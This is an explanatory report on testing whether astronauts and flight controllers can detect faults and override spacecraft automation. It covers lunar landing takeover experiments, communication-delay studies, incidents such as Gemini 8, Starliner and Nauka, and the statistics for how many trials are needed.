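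A pilot using the scale may give a rating of 2.5 but not 3.5, because 3.5 falls between two levels and the pilot must choose one. The Bedford workload scale does allow 3.5, as Stephens, Vos and colleagues note in *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*. That rating would be just over NASA's limit of 3 for normal tasks.

Stephens and colleagues describe how NASA and Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, used the Cooper-Harper scale on early versions of the spacecraft. They began with about 100 tasks that a crew might do by hand on a trip to the International Space Station, narrowed these to about 30, and then chose 11 to evaluate. In 2008, ten astronauts flew the last 20 feet (6 metres) of a docking in a simulator. In 2010, five astronauts lined Orion up with the docking port from further away. Eleven of the 15 were experienced military test pilots, and none had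 helped to develop the tests.

The astronauts flew two cases, one with the station still and one with it swaying slightly. Each astronaut could practise for as long as they liked before flying at least two scored runs of each case. The docking began 4 degrees off line, to make any handling problem easier to see, and Orion closed in at about 3 centimetres per second. In both cases, 90 per cent of the ratings were Level 1, as were all the ratings for lining up with the port.

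These are good results for the vehicle, from the right kind of participants. But the runs were planned manual flights, so nobody had to notice a failure and take over from an autopilot. The astronauts wore office clothes instead of spacesuits and gloves, and the simulator gave them perfect navigation data. Several of the astronauts who lined Orion up with the port asked for a display that overlaid the navigation system's estimate on the camera picture, so they could check the estimate. Such a display would help with supervision as well as steering.

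NASA has also tested manual control for the Artemis lunar landers. Four test pilots and six astronauts rated the final approach in a simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center, using different control methods and different amounts of turning power. Engineers can use such tests to find out whether a lander is flyable by hand before they study how well a surprised pilot would fly it.

### Switching to manual during a lunar landing

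The most relevant experiment on the switch to manual control used a simulation of Altair, a lunar lander that NASA designed for its cancelled Constellation programme. Hainley, Duda and colleagues had 13 people each fly 24 approaches (*Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions*, 2013). All had experience with flight simulators, according to Hainley's thesis, *Lunar landing* (2011).

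Every approach began on full autopilot and then switched to one of three manual modes:

| Mode | What the person controlled | What stayed automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Pitch (tilting forwards and back) | Roll, yaw and descent rate |
| Middle | Pitch, roll and yaw | Descent rate |
| Hardest | Pitch, roll, yaw and descent rate, in steps | None of these four |

The lander held its attitude when the participant released the controller, and a guidance cue on the display showed how to steer. On half of the approaches, the landing site changed at the moment of the switch, so the participant also had to correct the course. The researchers measured workload with Bedford ratings and response times on a simple two-choice task. They measured situation awareness by having participants call out the altitude, fuel and terrain hazards.

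All participants reported that their workload was lowest before the switch and highest during it. After the switch, they took significantly longer to respond to the two-choice task and their callouts were less accurate. Hainley and colleagues found that these effects were larger when a person had to control more motions. Altair's size added to the difficulty, because a heavy lander responds sluggishly to the controls.

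Pitch control error was larger when the landing site changed (p = 0.0005). It also rose with the difficulty of the manual mode, but only when the site stayed the same (p = 0.025). Correcting for the new site may have produced so much error that it hid the differences between modes. A team that tested only landings with a changed site might then wrongly conclude that the choice of manual mode hardly matters.

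The findings support giving a pilot only the motions that need manual control. If the AI is steering towards the wrong place but controlling the descent well, leaving the descent rate automatic lets the pilot concentrate on steering. But if the fault is in the altitude sensor, the same arrangement leaves the dangerous task, controlling the descent, to the faulty system. The test therefore needs to include faults in different parts of the automation and require pilots to work out which control mode suits each fault.

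The fall in awareness also means that a team should not judge a takeover by tracking error alone. An astronaut may steer accurately to the new site without noticing that the fuel is nearly gone. Johnson, Duda and colleagues (2017) later built a computer model of the person and lander together to help explain how visual attention, workload and awareness changed at the switch. A validated model could help a team choose which situations to test with astronauts, whose time is scarce, but it would not replace the trials.

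The Altair experiment measured how much switching modes impaired performance while the spacecraft was working normally. It did not involve astronauts or learned AI, and participants had a guidance cue to follow, which a pilot might not be able to trust after a real failure. The experiment probably understates the difficulty of an unexpected takeover for people with the same training, although astronauts would have practised more.

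It also matters whether the pilot or the automation starts the switch. In *Analyzing the effects of dynamic task allocation on human-automation system performance*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 12 people chose when to switch between automatic and manual modes in a lunar landing simulator. The thesis also discusses adaptive automation, which hands over tasks by itself to keep a person involved without overloading them. Pilots who choose when to switch can check the fuel and altitude first, which they can't do if they receive control unexpectedly. If a design allows both kinds of switch, the team should test each of them.

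Displays can help people notice a failure so that they can take over. In another lander simulation, participants were better at detecting deliberate, unannounced navigation failures when the display included live sensor images of the terrain. Manual landings were within a metre of the site's centre with or without the images, so a test that measured only landing accuracy would have missed the benefit.

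### Whether a pilot chooses a better landing site

Changing the landing target takes less flying skill than taking over manually, but the new site still has to be better than the old one. Chua, Feigh and Braun (2010), in *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing*, extrapolated from experimental data to compare human pilots with an automated landing system. The pilots matched or outperformed the automated system in 18 per cent of the relevant cases, and they needed more fuel.

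The comparison depended on what counted as a good landing, so Chua and colleagues repeated it with different weights on the criteria. They also looked at how long pilots took to choose a site. The lander keeps descending while the pilot decides, so a site that was easy to reach at first may be hard or impossible to reach by the time the pilot chooses it.

This is evidence against letting crews change the target whenever they prefer another site. It is weaker evidence against giving them an override at all, because an override is meant for when the automated system is wrong. A system that usually chooses better than a pilot may still choose terribly when its map is out of date. A useful test would therefore report pilots' choices separately for approaches where the automation chose well and approaches where it chose badly.

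### Takeover after a failure in air traffic control

It is hard to find spaceflight studies that directly compare how quickly people take over after different kinds of automation fail. The best recent comparison comes from simulated air traffic control. Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students, who had to keep aircraft from passing too close together. Half used automation that resolved conflicts by itself. The others used a simpler aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the decision to the student.

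Each student worked through three 30-minute scenarios with ten conflicts in each. The automation missed two of the ten without warning, so the student had to find them and resolve them by changing one aircraft's altitude. Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts. They resolved about as many of these as the other students did, so a test that didn't measure response times would have found no significant difference.

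The twelve-second figure doesn't transfer to spaceflight, though twelve seconds that might be harmless over an airfield could be fatal near the lunar surface. The students with the simpler aid also got more practice during the scenarios because they had to judge and resolve every conflict themselves, which could explain some of their advantage. They acted faster, but they also intervened more often when aircraft would have passed safely.

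The simulation paused every three minutes so the students could rate their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. When students rated their workload one point above their own average, they were less likely to resolve a missed conflict, by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. Students did better when they reported more trust than usual, although an earlier experiment by the same group had linked higher trust to slower takeovers. Griffiths and colleagues failed to reproduce several of the earlier findings, so a programme should not yet use such ratings to decide automatically when an astronaut is fit to take over.

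### What crewed flights have shown

Spaceflight has a long record of manual flying, but most of it comes from planned tests. None of the cases in this table involved learned AI:

| Flight | Why a person was flying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 8, March 1966 | Emergency: a thruster stuck on | The crew stopped the spin and came home early |
| Progress M-34 at Mir, June 1997 | Planned test of docking by remote control | The cargo ship hit the station |
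| Crew Dragon Demo-2, May 2020 | Planned test | The capsule then docked automatically |
| Starliner Crew Flight Test, June 2024 | Planned test, then thruster failures | The capsule docked |
| Progress 94, March 2026 | Backup after an antenna failed to deploy | The cargo ship docked |
| Artemis II, April 2026 | Planned tests | The pilot praised the handling |

Gemini 8 is the clearest case of a crew saving a spacecraft through manual control. Neil Armstrong and David Scott had docked with an uncrewed target vehicle when the joined craft began to roll. They suspected the target and undocked, but the faulty thruster was on their own capsule, which then spun faster, at about one turn per second. Armstrong shut down the main manoeuvring thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. The crew survived despite their wrong first diagnosis because they had a second, independent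 way to control the capsule. A takeover test should check for that independence, because even a skilled pilot can't regain control if manual commands pass through the component that has failed.

The accident at Mir happened during a test of manual control. Vasily Tsibliyev, who had been in orbit for more than four months, was steering the Progress ship from inside the station using a television picture. The docking radar was off, so the crew had to judge distance and speed largely by eye. The ship came in too fast, struck a solar panel and punctured the Spektr module, which the crew sealed off to save the air in the rest of the station. Kud-Sverchkov's successful docking in 2026 shows that remote piloting can work, but neither case on its own is enough to estimate how often it does.

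On Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, Doug Hurley flew the capsule by hand at planned times before software completed the docking. Starliner's crew also did planned manual tests before five thrusters went offline during the approach to the station. Butch Wilmore flew part of the approach by hand, and controllers on the ground recovered four of the thrusters. Manual control and automation both depended on those thrusters.

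Artemis II provided the most recent planned test, with one handover from automatic to manual control and one back. Orion turned itself around to face its discarded rocket stage and stopped about 300 feet (90 metres) away, where NASA had planned for the crew to take control. Victor Glover flew towards a target on the stage, checked the fine handling at about 30 feet, backed away and repeated the exercise with a second target on the side. The demonstration lasted about 70 minutes, and NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that Orion then backed away automatically.

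Glover called the spacecraft "very precise" but found that it pitched and yawed quickly and rolled very slowly, according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026). After the flight, he told reporters that Orion "flew better than the sim in all areas", Aerospace America reported. NASA's public accounts of the flight include comments like these but no Cooper-Harper ratings, so outsiders can't compare Orion's handling with the limits in the agency's standard.

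His comparison is still useful. Pilots who train on a simulator that is harder to fly than the real spacecraft will probably find the real one manageable, but the engineers should find out what differs. A simulator that is harder to fly than the spacecraft near a rocket stage could be easier to fly than the spacecraft near the Moon, which would be dangerous.

The crew did less manual flying than planned. Reid Wiseman and Glover were due to repeat Koch and Hansen's deep-space test on the eighth day, so that engineers would have ratings from more than one pair of pilots, but flight controllers cancelled it. Dicht's *Artemis II Mission Day 8 Recap April 8* attributes the decision to a problem with liquid oxygen pressure in the service module. The decision was sensible, and it illustrates why crews get so little practice in flight, since a manual flying exercise is easy to drop when something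 else goes wrong.

### Whether manual control makes a mission safer

Supporters of manual control can cite Gemini 8, where a person dealt with a fault that no procedure had fully anticipated, while opponents can cite Mir, where manual flying endangered the spacecraft. Both arguments rest on memorable cases, and less dramatic ones are missing from the record. Joslin notes in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* that aviation reporting systems classify pilots' errors in detail but have no standard way to record when a pilot prevented an accident. He proposes a scale for recording this, with yes-or-no questions modelled on the Cooper-Harper and Bedford scales.

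Joslin tried the scale on voluntary safety reports from aviation, leaving out cases where pilots corrected their own mistakes or a colleague's. Nobody checks the accuracy of such reports, so they can't establish how often intervention works. A space programme could get better data by applying a similar scale to every simulator run and flight, and recording unnecessary interventions the same way.

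A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Manual control changes the chance of losing the lander by roughly

benefit = (f × s) − (u × c)

where *f* is the chance that the automation would crash, *s* is the share of those crashes the crew would prevent, *u* is the chance that the crew takes over from automation that was working, and *c* is the chance that such a takeover ends in a crash.

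Suppose the crew would prevent half of the crashes that automation failures would otherwise cause, but would take over unnecessarily on 5 per cent of landings and crash on 4 per cent of those. If the automation fails once in 100 landings, manual control prevents a loss on 0.5 per cent of landings and causes one on 0.2 per cent, so it is worth having. If the automation fails once in 1,000 landings, manual control prevents a loss on 0.05 per cent and still causes one on 0.2 per cent. The losses prevented and caused are equal at about one failure in 250 landings.

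Both sides can therefore be right, depending on the lander. A new vehicle with unproven automation probably needs a pilot who can take over, but once the automation has a long, good record, the same pilot could become the greater risk. Nobody knows *f* for a new lander, and the failures that matter most are those its designers left out of their estimate. That is a good reason to keep manual control on early flights while working to reduce *u* and *c*.

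Takeover tests can supply estimates of the other three numbers. They can also show the height below which unnecessary takeovers become so dangerous that the crew should only be able to abort. Requiring a second action to confirm a takeover would prevent some accidental takeovers but delay necessary ones, so the team has to measure both effects.

### Loss of skill

A pilot who rarely flies by hand may prevent fewer crashes and cause more. Automation contributes to this by taking away practice, as it did for the students in the cabin air study whose automated aid made the repairs.

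Some skills last longer than this suggests. The ground group in Moore and colleagues' study kept its driving and tracking skills over an eight-month gap, though steering a car was already familiar to them before the experiment. Landing a spacecraft also requires a pilot to remember unusual modes and limits, judge the remaining fuel and decide when to abort, and a crew could lose these abilities while keeping its manual control skills.

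A test team can measure the loss of skill directly by repeating the takeover test with the same crew after one, three and six months without practice, using a new failure each time. Each test also gives the crew practice, so some members should wait six months before their second test. If takeovers still succeed after three months but not after six, the crew needs a refresher at least every three months. On a voyage to Mars, the crew would need a simulator on board for these refreshers.

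## Testing with delayed or lost communication

A crew on the way to Mars will have to decide when to override the AI without being able to get an immediate answer from Earth, and controllers will have to supervise the vehicle using delayed data. Tests of either job have to reproduce the radio link as well as the vehicle.

### What delay does to an override

Suppose a signal takes *d* seconds to travel each way. The first sign of a wrong AI action reaches the controller *d* seconds after it appears on board, and the controller's command takes another *d* seconds to arrive. The whole round trip comes out of the time available:

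time left for controllers = time available − 2*d*

The controller's intervention time has to fit into what remains. In the invented landing where boulders appear 30 seconds before the last useful moment, the astronauts had a median intervention time of 24 seconds. If controllers were just as quick and their times varied as much, the delay alone would have this effect:

| One-way delay | Time left | Overrides that come too late |
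|---|---|---|
| None (crew on board) | 30 s | 21% |
| 1.3 s | 27.4 s | 32% |
| 4 s | 22 s | 62% |
| 12 s | 6 s | Nearly all |

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, but relaying and processing add to the delay. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025) predicts one-way delays of about 4 to 12 seconds on Artemis missions. Other NASA estimates give 4 to 14 seconds for the round trip, so a test team should measure the delay on the planned link instead of calculating it from the distance.

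*Autonomous Mission Operations* (Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues) gives the one-way signal time to Mars as about 182 seconds at the closest and 1,338 seconds at the farthest, so a round trip takes between 6 and 45 minutes. Controllers on Earth could not stop a bad landing there, but they would still have more than five hours to respond to a leak that takes six hours to become dangerous.

The controller also sees outdated information. With a 12-second delay, the lander has dropped 36 metres by the time the boulders appear on a screen in Houston. If the controller takes 20 seconds to decide, the command arrives when the lander is 18 metres above the ground, far below 60 metres, the lowest height at which it can still change its landing site. Even a command that arrives in time can be wrong, because "move 40 metres left" refers to a different spot once the vehicle has moved.

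Vera (2022) reports in NASA slides that a one-way delay of only 1.25 seconds kept Apollo controllers from effectively overseeing problems that developed quickly.

### Imposing delay, blackout and missing data

Delay is only one of the ways in which a crew can lose help from Earth. *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions* lists limited bandwidth and periods without contact as separate constraints. They affect an override differently, so a test has to impose them separately before combining them:

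| Condition | Effect on override from Earth | How a test imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The command is late and rests on old data | Hold voice, text, video, telemetry and commands for a fixed time in each direction |
| Blackout | No command arrives | Cut every link, once at a time the crew expects and once without warning |
| Low bandwidth | Controllers can send a command but lack evidence for it | Remove some telemetry, slow its updates or withhold images |
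| Intermittent contact | Commands arrive only during certain periods | Open the link for a few minutes at a time, with old messages still waiting |

A common shortcut in these tests is to delay the conversation between crew and controllers but not the data controllers receive. Controllers can then watch a fault develop live and know what the crew will ask before the question arrives. This setup is useful for studying how people talk across a delay, but it makes supervision look easier than it will be when the data is delayed too.

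Test staff need their own live view of the test, and they have to keep it from the controllers taking part. In NASA's HERA habitat, messages are delayed by up to five minutes each way, although the mission control room is just outside. NASA's *HERA Crew Navigates Communication Delays* explains that this setup lets scientists assess the crew's coordination in real time.

### The Deep Space Habitat study

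The most thorough experiment on delay in mission control took place at NASA's Johnson Space Center in May and June 2012. Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues put each of four crews in a mock-up called the Deep Space Habitat, while eight flight controllers supported the crew from another building. Each crew consisted of a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers.

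The crews repeated a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, such as moving water to a plant tank, cleaning an exercise machine and searching the outside of the habitat for damage with a camera. The one-way communication delay was 1.2, 5, 50 or 300 seconds. The researchers set aside the results for the two shortest delays because they could not separate the effect of the delay from that of training.

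Each of the two longer delays was tested in one normal session, two with equipment failures and two with a medical emergency. In the equipment sessions, a water valve stuck fully open after 30 minutes and did not respond to any commands. Forty-five minutes later, a power converter shut down, but the display still showed its switch as on. Both failures took some investigation to diagnose.

Crews did every session in two configurations. The baseline resembled the space station of the time, with voice communication, procedures in static documents and alarms that sounded when a reading left its limits. The other configuration added four things:

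- text messages between the crew and mission control
- electronic procedures that showed which step the crew member had reached
- a shared view of those procedures, so that controllers could follow the crew's progress
- the Advanced Caution and Warning System, which diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure

Like the version for Orion, this diagnosis software was conventional automation.

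With the baseline tools, the crews' average Bedford workload rating rose from 3.25 at a 50-second delay to 4.1 at a 300-second delay. Both ratings are above NASA's current limit of 3 for normal tasks but within its limit of 6 for failures. With the new tools, the average rating stayed level or fell slightly as the delay grew. These two trends differed by a statistically significant amount, although the tools did not significantly change crew workload overall.

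Crew comments help explain the rise. Crew members started new tasks while they waited for an answer, then had to remember where they had stopped. One wrote messages down in case mission control asked for a repeat minutes later. Text messages removed much of that burden because the crew could reread them.

The new tools helped controllers less than they helped the crew. Among the four busiest positions, workload tended to be higher at the longer delay and lower with the tools, but neither result quite reached statistical significance. Some controllers said the tools gave them more to watch, because they had to follow text windows and procedure displays as well as several voice channels. A tool that makes the crew less dependent on mission control can therefore add work for the people supervising from Earth.

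Crews completed only about one fewer activity with a 300-second communication delay than with a 50-second delay. Frank and colleagues suspect that the participants had spare capacity and tried harder. The participants rated the simulation's realism at 3.1 out of 5, mainly because the habitat was much simpler than a spacecraft, so the researchers think the study underestimated how much delay would harm a real mission.

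The order of the sessions weakens the comparison between the tools. Every crew used the baseline first, and the same valve and converter failed in all the equipment sessions, so crews had met these failures before they tried the diagnosis software. But practice should have helped at both delays, so it does not easily explain why the benefit appeared at the longer delay. Because the crews received all four additions together, the study cannot show which one helped.

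Two comments about the diagnosis software are the most revealing evidence on override. A crew member reported finishing the recommended procedure before mission control confirmed it. A controller wrote that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". Both comments describe success, but they also show that the controllers' approval was no longer a safeguard. If the software had named the wrong fault, their objection would have arrived after the crew had acted. The researchers did not include a wrong diagnosis in the test, so the study does not show whether the crew would have caught one alone.

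### Seven months on the space station

NASA later tried a different set of decision aids in orbit. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes the seven-month trial with the water quality analyser and 23 laptops. Astronauts used the software in 22 sessions and spent at most ten minutes a week on the two systems.

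After each water analysis, the crew member decided whether the analyser had worked properly and, if not, what to do next. The software offered its own assessment, graphs, diagrams and a list of recommended actions. Crew members also proposed the analyser's schedule for two weeks ahead and could reject the software's suggestions. The researchers asked them to consult the software before calling the ground.

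The crews judged the analyser's performance 15 times and were right 14 times, an overall score of 93 per cent. They recognised all 11 normal analyses and three of the four abnormal ones. Four abnormal cases are far too few to estimate how often an astronaut would miss a fault.

The software's scores need the same care:

| Software function | Correct | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 28 of 31 | Two of the three errors came from missing or late schedule updates |
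| Spotting unusual behaviour | 52 of 59 | Half of its ten alarms were false |
| Detecting a fault | 59 of 59 | Only four analyses contained a fault |
| Diagnosing the fault | 57 of 59 | It diagnosed only two of the four faults correctly |

One of the wrong diagnoses is a rare recorded case of a crew and a decision aid making an error together in space. The software detected a fault and attributed it to an empty sample bag. The crew agreed that something was wrong and recommended the software's response, a check for water leaks. The real cause was a bad container of buffer solution, which the engineers had not included in the software's model. The water for the analysis had come through a hose, so an empty bag could not have caused the fault. Nobody had planned this failure, but the use of the hose would be an excellent clue in a deliberately seeded one.

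The other diagnosis wrongly attributed a high temperature to the analyser's chiller. The whole cabin was too warm, but the software had no access to the cabin temperature. A crew can have evidence that neither the software nor mission control receives; an astronaut might have felt the heat, for example.

The trial also produced a clear success the first time the crew used the software to examine a bag sample. An underfilled bag stopped the analysis, and the astronaut found the cause and called down with the right next step. Earlier cases of the same fault had taken several rounds of questions, each of which would take a full round trip on a delayed link.

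Frank and colleagues conclude that an autonomous crew can manage systems such as the analyser and laptops with software support. The evidence is good for these two systems, but the trial imposed no delay and the crew could call Houston at any time. The two systems together produced 183 data items, compared with about 170,000 for the whole station. A later version of a related NASA demonstration adds many simulated faults in an experiment rack, which is a better test of what crews do when the automation needs correcting.

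### What delay does to a team

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes another station study, which did impose a delay. Three astronauts and 18 support staff carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way. NASA's mission operations staff chose 50 seconds because it was long enough to study without endangering the station. The delay covered voice, text and video but not telemetry.

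A companion paper from the same study found that crew well-being and communication quality were significantly lower in tasks with delayed communication. Both measures were self-ratings, and the tasks with and without delay were different, so the tasks themselves could explain some of the difference. The astronauts wanted harder tests, with more conversation, complex work and time-critical events, and they suggested simulators more often than the station for these tests. Their preference makes sense, because deliberately delaying a warning on a working space station would be unsafe.

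Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, reviewed 20 years of such work for NASA. Out of 52 studies, they found 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on delay. Only two of these covered delays like those expected at the Moon. Their summaries show several effects that matter for supervision:

- In a HERA experiment on passing messages through a team, four out of five messages reached their destination without delay. With a 180-second delay, only one in five did.
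- HERA crews ignored messages that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task.
- Mission control staff in one study said that delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew.
- In a laboratory study, teams repaired failures more slowly under delay, mainly when they communicated by voice.

Crews are often right to ignore an old message, but a crew that does so habitually could also ignore a valid order to stop the AI. A test should include both outdated messages and valid stop orders, and count how often the crew rejects each.

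Delay isn't always harmful. The laboratory study also found signs that teams without a delay were more prone to incorrect repairs. People who had taken part in simulated missions told Karasinski and colleagues in interviews that delay reduced distractions and micromanagement. A field study of simulated Mars exploration found that support staff made more frantic decisions with a five-minute delay than with a ten-minute one, apparently because they still hoped to influence events. A long delay makes it obvious that the crew has to decide. With the shorter delays expected at the Moon, controllers may keep trying to intervene after it is too late.

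Communication delays can also make it hard for flight controllers to do their own jobs. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reports a 21-day simulated mission in which controllers completed all their tasks when communication was in real time, but only 16.7 per cent when there was a 20-minute delay each way. The Deep Space Habitat study found almost no loss of completed work with a five-minute delay. The longer delay probably explains part of the difference, but the design of the tasks may also contribute, since a task that needs three answers from the crew takes two hours in round trips alone at the longer delay.

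Training appears to help. Karasinski and colleagues report that crews trained in a communication protocol rated their exchanges with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained crews rated the delayed days much lower. Project FUSION, a NASA-funded project, studied volunteers in HERA (EurekAlert!, 2026). According to MSUToday (2026), its researchers found that experience with the task, simple messages and a sense of shared leadership can help a crew and mission control keep their attention on the same things. Supervision requires attention to the same problem, but that doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis, as the water analyser case shows.

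NASA has designed an experiment to test the effects of communication delays at lunar distances. Upasani and colleagues plan to pair one person acting as a crew member with another acting as a flight controller, with delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds between them. They will measure workload, situation awareness and performance in normal and off-nominal tasks to find the delay at which these begin to worsen. Adding an incorrect AI action to the tasks would show whether overriding the AI becomes difficult at a shorter delay than ordinary cooperation does.

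### Commanding robots from orbit

Moving the supervisor closer to the machine shortens the delay. Astronauts orbiting Mars could command robots on the surface with a delay of seconds or less, while controllers on Earth would wait many minutes. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tested this arrangement with astronauts on the space station commanding robots on Earth.

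In 2017 and 2018, as part of ESA's METERON programme, astronauts used a tablet to give tasks to Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot in a mock Martian landscape at a DLR laboratory near Munich. The astronauts chose each task, such as inspecting a solar panel, and the robot worked out its own movements. In another METERON experiment, in November 2019, Luca Parmitano steered a rover in the Netherlands and picked up rocks with a hand controller that let him feel the forces on the robot's arm. ESA put the average round-trip delay at a little over 0.8 seconds.

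A later DLR and ESA project, Surface Avatar, combined the two methods. An astronaut could give a robot a task or control it directly, and switch between these levels of autonomy when the robot needed help. By July 2025, when Jonny Kim took part, the astronaut commanded a team of four robots.

Direct control keeps the operator continuously busy with one robot. Giving tasks leaves time for the other three, but the operator then has to notice which of them has gone wrong. Switching from a task command to direct control is a takeover, so this is a good setting for measuring intervention time.

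These experiments showed that astronauts can do useful work both ways with a delay of under a second. A completed task is weaker evidence that they can supervise a robot, because the robot may have made no error worth catching. A follow-up could make one robot report that it had connected a cable when the plug was still loose, and record whether the astronaut checked the camera image and took over. Running this test with one robot and with four would show how much the extra robots reduce the astronaut's chance of noticing the error.

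### When controllers could not intervene

Two incidents in low Earth orbit show that controllers can lose the ability to override even where signal delay hardly matters.

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight to orbit on 20 December 2019, without a crew. Its mission clock had taken the wrong time from the rocket and was about 11 hours off. The capsule therefore missed the engine firing meant to put it in the right orbit, and its thrusters burned propellant to hold a precise attitude it did not yet need. Controllers sent commands to correct this, but radio link problems delayed the commands. By the time the capsule was in a stable orbit, it had used too much propellant to reach the space station, and it landed two days later.

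NASA's review found two software errors and an intermittent fault in the link from the ground. A test of the clock alone or the link alone would not have reproduced the emergency. Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, suggested that astronauts on board might have saved the docking. They would have had no radio delay, but would still have had to realise that the clock was wrong while the capsule behaved as if it were right. Only a test with a crew who had not been warned about the fault could have supported his claim.

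In the second incident, on 29 July 2021, the Russian module Nauka began firing its thrusters without warning about three hours after docking with the space station, which turned the whole station. Controllers countered the rotation with thrusters on another Russian module and a docked cargo ship. The station was out of its normal attitude for about 45 minutes, and NASA's flight director, Zebulon Scoville, later said it had turned about one and a half revolutions. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a brief software failure.

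Controllers knew almost at once that something was wrong, but Nauka could take direct commands only while it was in range of ground stations in Russia, and the next pass was more than an hour away. The signal delay was a fraction of a second, but the wait to deliver a stop command was longer than a signal's round trip to Mars. A team calculating how much time controllers have left to act therefore has to count the longest wait for contact as well as the signal's round trip. The other thrusters limited the damage because controllers could reach them by a different route.

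In both incidents, software did the wrong thing and the people responsible for it had no quick way to stop it. Neither incident involved learned AI, but a learned controller would present the same problem.

### Who may decide without Earth

Some losses of contact can be predicted to the minute. On 6 April 2026, Orion lost contact with Earth for roughly 40 minutes as it carried the Artemis II crew behind the Moon. Four days later, hot gas around the capsule interrupted the link again during re-entry. The Eurasia Review opinion article *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* cites both blackouts in arguing that people should set the limits of onboard decisions before contact ends.

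The argument is sound, and those limits should depend on how much time controllers have to respond. If a diagnosis aid near Mars proposes a repair that can wait until tomorrow, controllers can keep a veto. If the repair has to start within ten minutes, the crew must have the authority to accept or reject it and the readings needed to judge it. Crews in the Deep Space Habitat study knew less about the systems than the specialists on the ground, and giving them authority to decide would not by itself have closed that gap. If even the crew would be too slow, a runtime guard or an abort approved in advance has to act.

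An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to receive the authority. According to Frank, NASA's plans for Gateway, a station in orbit around the Moon, required it to operate for up to 21 days without contact when no crew was present. *When the Eyes Don't Have It* (Badger, Hollaway and Taylor, 2020) notes that such long uncrewed periods complicate human control and require changes to the usual relationship between operators and automation. In the extreme case, AstroForge plans to send no commands after its spacecraft separates from the rocket, so every decision has to be settled before launch.

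Eurasia Review suggests that a written authorisation should state where the vehicle may go, which actions it may take, which reserves it must keep, and which decisions need fresh approval. A rover that has lost and recovered its position could resume an approved route but not enter unexamined ground. The limits also have to suit the phase of flight, since a rover can stop and wait but a capsule in re-entry cannot. If the limits are very narrow, a rover might miss a brief event that its scientists would have wanted it to record.

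During a simulated delay, testers can check whether the crew and the controllers understand who has authority over the AI by asking each group separately who may cancel its current action and until when. If both groups say they can, they may send conflicting commands, and if each names the other, nobody will act.

### When contact returns

When controllers regain contact, the vehicle may not be in the state they expect. The crew may have switched off equipment, the AI may have changed its plan, and a command sent before the blackout may not have arrived yet. Suppose the crew has shut down cooling pump A because it was overheating. If a controller working from older data sends a command to shut down pump B and rely on A, the cooling stops, even though both decisions were reasonable.

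A test of the handover could run as follows:

1. The team cuts the link while a command from the ground is still in the queue. The command is correct at that moment.
2. During the blackout, the crew deals with a fault and overrides the AI once. The AI also makes one error that the crew has not been told to look for.
3. The link returns with the current telemetry but only part of the history.
4. Before sending anything that could change the vehicle, controllers state who or what is in control, what has changed, and which earlier commands no longer apply.
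5. The team compares their answers with the simulator's record, then lets them continue.

The main measures are how long controllers take to understand the situation correctly, how many harmful commands they send before then, and whether anyone stops the outdated command. The team should also check whether the controllers find the AI's unnoticed error. They might catch it because they are looking at the vehicle afresh, but they may miss it if they assume that the crew has already checked everything.

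Software can stop some outdated commands from being carried out. According to Eurasia Review, a communication protocol can delete a message after a set time, but a message that has not expired may still be wrong for the vehicle's present state. Engineers can attach a condition to the command, such as "shut down pump B only if pump A is running". The team then needs a test run with a faulty sensor on pump A, because the software will carry out a dangerous command if the sensor wrongly shows that pump A is running.

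In some runs, the link should also fail again a minute or two after it returns. If controllers have taken back authority but not finished the handover when this happens, the crew will be unsure whether it may act. The crew and controllers need a rule for that case, and the test should show whether both follow the same one.

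## Judging whether the results are good enough

A reviewer has to accept or reject the test report. Suppose astronauts in a lander simulator stopped the AI in time in all 20 trials. A crew that fails one time in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of succeeding in all 20.

### How many trials are enough

If an override fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer can work out how high the failure rate would have to be for a perfect record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

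p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials, *p* is about 14 per cent. Statisticians call this the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, and 3 divided by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials needed to support a claim:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(success rate claimed)

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
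|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of overrides succeed | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% succeed | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% succeed | 299 | 473 |

Sherry and Bashatah suggest a limit of 0.1 per cent late interventions. Showing that this limit has been met would take 2,995 trials without a failure, more than any programme will run with astronauts.

The team has to choose a column before the test. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then adds 34 more, it gives itself two chances to pass, and its confidence falls below 95 per cent.

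A strict test can also reject a good design. Operators who succeed 99 per cent of the time have only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. If the test has 93 trials and allows one failure, their chance of passing rises to 76 per cent.

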